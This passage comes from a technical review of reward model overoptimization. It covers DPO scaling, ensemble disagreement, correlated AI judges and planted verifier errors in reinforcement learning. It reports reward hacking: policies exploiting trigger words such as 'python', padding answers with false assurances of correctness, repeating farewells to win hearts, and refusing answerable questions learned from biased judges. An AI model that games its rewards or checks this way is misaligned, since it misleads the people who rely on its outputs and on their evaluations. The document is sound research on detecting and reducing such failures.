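Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which treats the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), multiplied by a constant, as the reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of KL constraint. Their gold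 measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the curves well, but the parabola in d that they had used for best-of-n fit about as well.

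With a loose KL constraint, performance often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, too early for repeated exposure to the same comparisons to explain the decline. Rafailov and colleagues argue that too many policies fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset contains one label preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. One policy that achieves this splits all its probability evenly between A and B. Another gives nearly all its probability to C, which nobody has judged, and splits the rest evenly between A and B. More labels comparing A and B would not rule out the second policy.

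Experiments in a toy environment confirmed that all three methods move substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. This makes coverage error a plausible cause of the humps, but some of the decline may reflect a difference between GPT-4's preferences and those of the humans who labelled the data.

### Curves measured with people

Choi and colleagues tested their formula on datasets in which several people had rated the same items. They treated one rater's scores as the proxy and the average of the other raters' scores as the gold measure. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items, then predicted the gain on the rest at a KL divergence of 0.10. They also made a prediction from variances alone, which is correct if the proxy's error is uncorrelated with the gold measure.

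| Items rated | Average gain | Average error using A and B | Average error using variances alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.088 |
| Translations | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.623 |
| Stories | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.021 |

The assumption of uncorrelated error did nearly as well for stories but failed badly for translations. That failure is not clear evidence against independent noise, because the average of the other raters is itself noisy, which inflates the estimated variation in quality and therefore the predicted gain. These curves also cover only very mild optimization (even best-of-2 normally has a KL divergence of 0.19), so they provide no evidence about a later peak.

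*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a social chat model that Meta developed for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before each release, the team measured how often a reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old one's. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from users, but it reduced depth of engagement by 2.9% in a randomized test on users, whereas version 11 had raised it by 18.2%. Nie and colleagues blamed overfitting to the reward model and capped later win rates at 65%, after which engagement gains returned. One bad version is weak evidence for an overoptimization curve, especially since the versions also differed in their training data.

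The accuracy of their reward models is better evidence about the cause. A model trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024 was correct on 72.5% of the September pairs drawn from existing conversations, but on only 56–58% of pairs in three later batches. On pairs from live chats with annotators, its accuracy fell from 61% to 50–51%, about chance. The annotation guidelines had barely changed, and training on each new batch restored accuracy on that batch, as we would expect if the cause were coverage error.

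Label noise seems to have mattered less. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair. Reward models trained on one randomly chosen annotator's verdict per pair did as well as models trained only on unanimous pairs (71.0% against 70.9%, when tested on unanimous pairs). But the unanimous dataset was smaller, so its cleaner labels may have made up for its size.

### What a gold model hides

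A proxy's error relative to human intent has two parts:

proxy − intent = (proxy − gold) + (gold − intent).

When the gold model also generates the labels, the experiment measures only how well a reward model learns from them. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their results, and those of Aouad and colleagues, therefore cannot show whether the labels were right.

Even with people as the gold measure, the problem remains if the same kind of people supplied the labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would give a reply a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, weighting this prediction at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on live users.

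| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The curve has no downturn when measured by heart reactions. But users often give hearts to friendly farewells, and the most strongly optimized version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly in the middle of a conversation. An analyst who used hearts as the gold measure would have missed this. The fall in helpfulness is less conclusive because Han and colleagues trained on several objectives at once, so putting more weight on hearts left less for helpfulness.

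A gold model may also misjudge the unusual outputs that optimization finds. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 30,000 samples, it chose a description of a pothole as a structural weakness that lets in water, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55. Their proxies and gold model were all versions of GPT-3, so any mistakes they shared would have made the measured gap too small. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the proxies and the gold model from different families.

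### Which shapes are informative

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of scores, so its gold curve depends on a single function. Let h(u) be the average gold reward of outputs at percentile u of the proxy score, with u running from 0 to 1. The average gold reward of the winner is then

R(n) = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · h(u) du.

Random error, a bias that all raters share, and failure on unfamiliar outputs affect the curve only through h. If they produce the same h, they produce the same curve, so measuring the curve more precisely won't distinguish them.

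Even the direction of a curve is hard to extrapolate. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state that gold reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. This requires a condition missing from their theorem, that h, the average gold reward at a given proxy score, also changes direction at most once. Suppose outputs have gold reward 1 if their proxy scores lie between the 80th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. Average gold reward then rises to 0.50 at n = 9, falls to 0.02 at n = 100 and rises again to 0.63 at n = 10,000.

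The response to new labels is more informative than the shape of any one curve, especially if the laboratory varies which outputs it labels.

| Observation | Causes that fit |
|---|---|
| Gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but never falls | Noise, or a shared bias unrelated to quality |
| Gold reward peaks and then falls | Heavy-tailed noise, misspecification or coverage error |
| Gold reward falls below its starting level under best-of-n | Misspecification, coverage error, or noise that is worse on bad outputs |
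| More labels on the same kinds of output keep raising the peak | Noise, or fine distinctions that take many labels to learn |
| More labels on the same kinds of output stop raising the peak | Misspecification, or coverage error on other kinds of output |
| Labels on optimized outputs raise the peak after ordinary labels have stopped doing so | Coverage error |
| The label source approves more and more while an independent measure falls | Misspecified labels, or competition between training objectives |

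## Do separately trained reward models share the error? Ensemble disagreement

A laboratory working with real preferences has no gold reward, so it cannot plot an overoptimization curve, but it can compare reward models with one another using only labels. It trains several reward models, optimizes a policy against one of them and scores the resulting outputs with the rest. If the other models give lower scores, part of the apparent gain came from errors specific to the first model. If they give equally high scores, either the outputs are good or all the models share the same error.

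### One model to train, another to measure

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy against one, the "train" model, and used the other, the "test" model, only to score that policy. The two scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples, then the train model's average score rose above the test model's. Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger ones were more robust.

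Because the halves contain different comparisons, a rater's slip should affect only one of the two models. But both halves came from the same pool of raters, working under the same instructions on the same kinds of output. Both models may therefore fail in the same way, so Bai and colleagues call the check inconclusive. The gap between the models may also exaggerate the final model's accidental errors, because a model trained on half the data is probably noisier than one trained on all of it.

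The earlier mixture of random error and length bonus, each with variance one half, shows how much the check can miss. Both models share the bonus, but their random errors are separate. If the train model picks the best of 16 outputs, the winner's average score is 2.50 under the train model and 1.87 under the test model, but its average quality is only 1.25. The gap between the two scores is therefore only half the amount by which the train model overstates quality. In general, the fraction detected equals the fraction of the total error variance that comes from errors specific to each model.

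### The algebra of shared and specific error

With J reward models, write the score that model j gives an output as

r_j = q + c + u_j,

where q is the output's quality, c is the error that all the models share and u_j is the error specific to model j. Assume that all the errors average zero, are independent of one another and that the u_j have equal variance. Averaging the J scores leaves c untouched and divides the variance of the specific part by J, so

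variance of the averaged error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Define disagreement as the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. Both q and c cancel when one subtracts the mean, which leaves

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u).

Disagreement therefore measures only the specific error, the part that averaging reduces. An analyst has to subtract each model's arbitrary constant for each prompt before computing disagreement. Otherwise, models that rank every output identically will appear to disagree.

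The table compares two ensembles of five reward models each. Quality again has a variance of 1, so a perfect scorer picking the best of 16 would get an average quality of 1.77.

| | Mostly specific error | Mostly shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of shared error | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Variance of specific error | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Expected disagreement | 1.60 | 0.08 |
| Variance of the averaged error | 0.45 | 1.02 |
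| Average score of the winner, best of 16 | 2.13 | 2.51 |
| Quality of the winner | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Quality of the winner with 50 members | 1.69 | 1.25 |

Members of the first ensemble disagree 20 times as much as members of the second, yet the first ensemble chooses better outputs and would improve much more with extra members. A laboratory that used disagreement to measure risk would wrongly trust the second ensemble more.

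Disagreement within an ensemble may not show which outputs it has scored wrongly. If the models' errors are normally distributed with the same variance on every output, the disagreement about an output is statistically independent of the error in its average score. Disagreement can flag bad scores only if the models' errors vary more on some outputs than on others.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested whether ensemble disagreement predicts reward model error. Gleave and Irving trained ensembles to judge summaries, giving each member a new final layer and a different random half of the comparisons. In one experiment, they took the labels from a model trained on all the human data, so they knew each ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.36 at best. In another, they used disagreement to choose 4,096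 human-labelled comparisons for training, and the resulting models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained language model.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of an ensemble's scores, however clever, can measure its shared error. Take any quantity h that varies between outputs and averages zero. Add it to quality and subtract it from every model's error:

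q′ = q + h and e′_j = e_j − h.

Here e_j = c + u_j is the total error of model j. Then q′ + e′_j = q + e_j, so every score stays the same, and so does every average, correlation and measure of disagreement computed from the scores.

Suppose h is a bonus for length. Either long answers are better and the models score them correctly, or length has no value and all the models overrate it. Both explanations predict the same scores. Adding a hundred more models would not help, because we could still count h as quality instead of error in each model's score. If h equals the shared error c, counting it as quality leaves no shared error.

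Some outside measure of quality is therefore necessary, but a single noisy one can make the shared error look larger than it is. Suppose a person rates each output, and the rating equals quality plus an independent error η with variance τ². Subtracting the rating from model j's score leaves e_j − η. The same −η appears in every model's apparent error, so the estimated variance of the shared error is Var(c) + τ². If the models share no error and τ² = 0.5, the analyst will find a shared error of variance 0.5, all of it from the rater.

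Two independent ratings solve this problem. The analyst subtracts the first rating from one model's score and the second from another's, then computes the covariance of the two differences:

Cov(e_j − η₁, e_k − η₂) = Cov(e_j, e_k) = Var(c).

The slips drop out because they are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors. But if both raters like flattery as much as the reward models do, subtracting their ratings removes the flattery bonus from both differences, and the estimated shared error is zero. Using two raters from the original pool could therefore hide the misspecification the analyst is looking for. Afrin and Shihab recommend checks that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a separate AI judge.

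In simulations, the two-check method came within 0.002 of the true variance, but usable checks were harder to find in practice. Two AI judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them was a poor measure of quality on those prompts.

Afrin and Shihab also used the method to compute a certificate, an upper limit on the error that a search among candidate answers could exploit. They tested it on GSM8K, using the known answers as one check and a reward model as the other. The certificate was valid but uninformative in all 855 cases. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the median variance estimate was 0.017. They calculated that a useful certificate would require about 100,000 pairs.

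### Ensembles against a gold model

The most encouraging results come from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to supply the labels, but in some runs flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds.

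Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, averaging the five scores prevented overoptimization when the labels were clean but not when they were noisy. Using the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, prevented it in both cases. Compared with single models, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and disagreement-penalty methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

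Disagreement also grew during training, as expected if some errors are specific to individual ensemble members. When a policy optimized the average score with clean labels, the variance between members nearly tripled. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold. The policy was evidently finding outputs that some members overrated and others did not.

This is good evidence that ensembles expose accidental errors, but the design excludes the errors they are least able to expose. Because the gold model supplied the labels, no bias in those labels could count as an error. The five members were also trained on the same flipped labels. Different seeds led them to learn those mistakes differently, but a mistake that all five learned would not show up as disagreement. An error that an ensemble shares can therefore still be noise, meaning that redrawing the labels would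 remove it.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human labels and varied more of the training process. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles accurately.

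On ordinary test data the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. They disagreed much more about which output was best. Given 16 summaries of the same post, two of the largest reward models ranked the same one first 57% of the time if they started from the same pretrained model and 40% if they did not (chance would give 6%).

Scores for the winners show the same pattern. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 points above the average summary. The gain was 1.96 points, or 11% less, when scored by models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and 1.68 points, or 24% less, when scored by models with a different pretraining seed. Varying only the fine-tuning seed would therefore have missed more than half of the exaggeration found by varying the pretraining seed.

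A loss of 24% is still less than the noise view would predict. These models ordered 71% of test pairs correctly, and at that accuracy the formula for unbiased reward models gives a loss of 61% when measured by a second model with independent errors. Shared bias could explain the difference, but so could two kinds of noise. All 25 models learned from the same comparisons, so random mistakes in those labels may have given them the same errors. The test labels may also contain mistakes. If 18% of them were wrong at random, the models' true accuracy would be about 84%, and the formula would then give the observed loss of 24% even with independent errors. Two raters who each erred that often would agree 70% of the time, within the 60–75% that Coste and colleagues give as typical.

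Eisenstein and colleagues then combined the models into ensembles of five. The table shows how often the best-of-n winner beat an output of the starting model, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. Here n was 64 for summaries and 32 for the assistant, and the ensembles averaged their members' scores.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
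|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Both kinds of ensemble helped in every row, and varying the pretraining seed helped more. Reinforcement learning was a harder test. When a single reward model of the smallest size drove training on the assistant task, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the score that the larger reward model gave the policy from 1.43 to −0.35. With an ensemble of five pretraining seeds, the score peaked at 1.75 at an intermediate penalty and fell only to 1.22. The ensemble delayed and reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. A separate AI judge that was not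 trained on the preference data showed a greater decline than the larger reward model did, so the larger model probably shared some of the smaller models' errors.

### Habits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for ways the trained policies had drifted far from the data. On the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, roughly half of the answers were lists. Three of the five models produced the same rise when used alone. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. The news summaries, which training rewarded only for being factual, became shorter and dropped numbers, since making fewer claims leaves fewer chances for error.

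The ensemble could not prevent these habits, because its members all gave outputs higher scores for having them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected outputs but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The ensemble members agreed in all three tasks, but the underlying faults seem to differ. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so there is little sign that raters liked them. This suggests coverage error, or an association the models acquired in pretraining. Raters did slightly prefer longer Reddit summaries and more copying, and optimization amplified this into a large change. The factuality reward did not measure how informative summaries were, so their growing vagueness looks like the result of an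 omitted attribute.

### More members, same average

Suppose each member of an ensemble comes independently from the same training process, and let r̄ be the average of all the reward models that this process could produce. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as the number of members n grows, the target reward of a policy that optimizes their average under a KL penalty approaches that of the policy that optimizes r̄. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n or faster.

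A large enough ensemble recovers the ideal policy if r̄ equals the target reward. If r̄ contains a bias, adding members makes the ensemble converge more predictably on the policy that exploits that bias.

The proof bounds the difference in target reward by a constant times the distance between the ensemble's average and r̄, and that distance shrinks as 1/√n because the members are independent. For rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is at most about 7 when the penalty weight β is 1, but it can reach about 5 billion when β is 0.1. The theorem therefore gives the limit that a growing ensemble approaches, but under strong optimization, where β is small, it is no useful guide to how many members are enough.

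### Crowds of AI judges

AI judges might seem more diverse than copies of one reward model, because different companies train them on different data. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open another. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the correct answer. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, nine judges carry the information of

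9 / (1 + 8φ)

independent ones. This follows from the algebra of shared error, where φ is the shared part's proportion of the error variance. Kohli measured φ = 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would carry no more than 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72% of questions, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing one judge per family did not help, and the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

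Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, on which people also split. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only 2.7 effective votes. Another test was closer to a reward model's work because it used RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The panel provided 2.0 effective votes on this test and was right 92.7% of the time, less often than its best member (95.5%). The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, so the exact figures may differ for current models.

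*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) shows how such correlations can affect training. Rentschler and Roberts trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and rewarded it according to how likely an evaluator was to answer "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" When the model was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In longer runs, accuracy then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer was correct.

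Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators, three of them from other model families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. When they returned to a single evaluator and gave it the true answer on just 1% of prompts, accuracy declined only slightly.

Shared errors can also make a policy too cautious. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes judges that doubt a whole kind of correct answer. A model trained on their verdicts learns to refuse questions with that kind of answer, even when it could answer them correctly. Using a jury instead of a single judge does not remove the refusals.

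### What high and low disagreement license

If reward models disagree strongly about optimized outputs, they cannot all be right, and some of the apparent gain under the model used in training is probably false. Averaging should recover part of the loss. But strong disagreement does not show that careless labels are the cause, because coverage error can also produce it. This happened in the earlier example of answer length, where the models also shared a much larger error that their disagreement did not reveal.

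If an independent measure has already shown that quality fell, low disagreement between the reward models rules out errors specific to individual models as the main cause, and adding more models of the same kind will help little. Without such a measure, low disagreement could mean either that the outputs are excellent or that every model rewards the same failure.

Finding the source of a shared error requires changing what the models have in common, one ingredient at a time.

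| What differs between the reward models | Errors that can appear as disagreement |
|---|---|
| Random seed for fine-tuning | Accidents of training |
| Labels, drawn afresh from the same source | Too few labels, or careless ones |
| Pretrained language model | Associations learned before fine-tuning |
| Raters or their instructions | A bias or unintended standard in the labels |
| Kinds of output that people label | Coverage error |

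If the reward models disagree about the optimized outputs only after one of these changes, whatever was changed probably contributed to the error. For instance, if an overrated list loses its high score only when new raters supply the labels, that suggests the two groups of raters have different tastes. The comparison cannot show which group's taste is closer to what the designers want.

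## What random and systematic errors do when planted in a verifier

Comparing reward models can show that they share an error, but an analyst still has to infer its cause. Experimenters can instead choose the cause by planting an error in a verifier that is almost always right. They train a policy on the altered verifier's verdicts, then measure the policy's accuracy with the original verifier.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verifier error. A random error depends only on whether the output is right. For example, the verifier might accept 20% of wrong outputs, whatever they look like. A systematic error depends on a property of the prompt or the output, as when the verifier accepts any answer that contains a certain word. A policy can learn to add the word, but it cannot learn to make a random acceptance more likely. The distinction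 therefore depends on whether a policy can exploit the error, not on whether a retrained verifier would repeat it.

### Why random errors shrink the signal

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy generates several outputs for the same prompt. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

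Let a be the verifier's false positive rate, b its false negative rate and s the share of outputs that are right. A right output earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference is

J = 1 − a − b.

The average reward is m = a + Js. Subtracting it leaves J(1 − s) for right outputs and −Js for wrong ones. After division by the standard deviation, the gap between them is

J / √(m(1 − m)).

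If half the outputs are right and both error rates are 20%, the gap is 1.2, compared with 2.0 under a perfect verifier.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive that accuracy in training without a KL penalty should rise if J is positive, drift without direction if J is zero and fall if J is negative. In their model, any positive J eventually leads to perfect accuracy, and the noise determines only how long that takes.

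They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They used unit tests, which check a program's results on sample inputs, to get the true verdicts, then flipped these at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of held-out problems. The table gives its accuracy after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy |
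|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. The collapse at J = −0.1 was surprisingly severe for a small negative value. Rad and colleagues note that outputs over the length limit scored zero, which may have added false negatives and pushed J lower. The runs were also too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have matched the clean one.

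False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, which the formula may explain. When 12.8% of outputs are right, the gap is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, because accepting wrong outputs increases the standard deviation. False negatives should do more harm once more than half the outputs are right.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues planted random and systematic errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, and tested them on 500 further problems. They generated new problems throughout training so the models could not rely on memorized answers.

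| Error planted in the verifier | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy of OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that set out formulas in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
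| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo3-7B finished well behind when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. Systematic false negatives also delayed learning, because the policy had to learn to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

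Systematic false positives had much worse effects. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Almost every output then earned the same reward, so there was little difference in reward to learn from and accuracy stopped improving. False positives triggered by the word "Certainly" also produced a plateau, but those triggered by "python" drove accuracy far below its starting level, which random errors with a positive J should not do.

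The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But the evidence comes from one simple task, with errors the experimenters chose by hand.

### Why the starting error rate did not predict the outcome

The verifier gave an answer containing "python" the same reward as a right answer. Using the word is easier to learn than how to solve the problems, because the same word earns the reward every time, whereas each problem has its own right answer. The effect on accuracy then depends on the behaviour that comes with the word. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" put it in front of mostly correct working, while those rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling a program and invented its result.

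Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage. They take outputs from the untrained policy, compute each one's advantage under the true verifier, A\*, and average it over the set S of outputs that contain the trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|S|) · Σ A\*(y), summed over outputs y in S.

A positive value means outputs with the trigger are right more often than average. They also measured how often the trigger appeared before training, then trained a separate policy for each of 51 three-word triggers, including these four.

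| Trigger | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. For example, the policy rewarded for "reason step by" repeated its instructions and never answered. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually had no effect, because the policy dropped them as it learned to answer correctly. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread alongside right answers and cause a plateau, even when they were rare.

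The starting error rate would have been a poor predictor of the damage. Even if every output containing "reason step by" was wrong, the verifier at first accepted only about 16% of wrong answers, so J was at least 0.84. A verifier that accepted 50% of wrong answers at random had a J of 0.5 but did far less damage. In another comparison, verifiers that accepted near misses only above or only below the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides. The policies trained with the one-sided verifiers still ended up less accurate, probably because the reward pushed their answers consistently in one direction.

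The same fault can also ruin training for one policy and barely affect another. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so it learned almost as if the verifier were perfect.

Policies have less incentive to exploit a trigger that works less reliably. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, those answers earned 0.5 on average, while right answers earned 1. The policies stopped exploiting the word and learned with only a slight delay. When the verifier accepted such answers 80% of the time, the policies learned much more slowly but did not fully collapse.

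### Why studies of random error disagree

Published results on random errors seem to conflict. In a study by Lv and colleagues, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by only about four points (72.0% against 75.9%). Other experiments found losses of up to 30.7 points from random flips. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of verifier errors and argue that differences in error type and training method explain most of the conflict.

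With a KL penalty, random errors can lower the accuracy a policy eventually reaches. Fresh random errors average out over many outputs, so the policy effectively optimizes the average verdict, which is higher for right outputs than for wrong ones by J instead of 1. If training does not divide by the standard deviation, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of a right output by exp(J/β) instead of exp(1/β). With β = 0.2, a policy that starts at 20% accuracy would reach 97% under a perfect verifier but only 75% at J = 0.5, however long it trained.

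El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove a similar result for GRPO with a KL penalty. Random errors lower final accuracy, but it stays above the starting level as long as J is positive. The losses of up to 30.7 points come from their experiments, and may be partly due to omitting clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the policy. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about six points.

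This is consistent with the earlier result that independent noise leaves the optimal policy's target reward unchanged under a KL penalty. When a verifier can only score an output 0 or 1, its errors depend on whether that output is correct, so they are not independent noise. They narrow the reward gap between right and wrong outputs, which has the same effect as a stronger penalty.

How the errors are grouped matters too. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B without a KL penalty on a small set of Python problems, with the model writing 16 programs for each problem. Some runs flipped the verdicts on all 16 programs together, while others flipped each program's verdict separately. With 10% of verdicts flipped, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.891 when they were flipped together and to 0.864 when they were flipped separately. Each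 noisy setting had only two to six runs, so the exact difference is uncertain.

Dividing by the standard deviation can explain such a difference. Lv and colleagues flipped all the verdicts on a question together, which is the milder kind of error. This reverses every advantage in the group, so at a flip rate of 10% the average signal is 80% of the clean one. If verdicts instead flip separately and only one program in 16 is right, the verifier accepts about 1.5 wrong programs for every 0.9 right ones. The standard deviation then rises, and by the formula above the signal falls to about 54% of the clean one.

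Even whole-group flips eventually lowered scores in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. Late in training, the average score was 0.6 points lower than in clean training at a flip rate of 20%, 2.0 lower at 30% and 8.4 lower at 40%. The confidence interval at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so these results do not establish a safe error rate.

Some studies that report large harm from "noisy" data planted systematic errors rather than random ones. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments that replaced correct reference answers with the policy's own wrong answers. Performance fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These errors are systematic because they reward mistakes the policy already tends to make.

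The remaining disagreement concerns the models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of rewards, although J was still 0.4. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained on completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from true ones. Rad and colleagues' account predicts no learning from random rewards, because their J is zero.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such gains mainly to test problems in the model's training data. On newly generated problems, random or incorrect rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B little or not at all. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards helped both Qwen and Llama on some tasks, and instead emphasizes how well a model already handles the type of task. Under either explanation, gains on familiar benchmarks despite a noisy reward are weak evidence that the reward is sound. Of the 46 studies in Gupta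 and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so this concern applies widely.

### Error rates that drift

These experiments suggest a way to diagnose an unknown error. A laboratory can check a sample of the policy's outputs against a trusted standard at the start and end of training and calculate the verifier's error rates each time.

| Error | What happens to the error rates | Typical effect on accuracy |
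|---|---|---|
| Random | Both stay constant | Slower learning, sometimes a lower endpoint |
| False positive that the policy can trigger | False positive rate climbs | Plateau or collapse |
| False negative that the policy can avoid | False negative rate falls | Delay |
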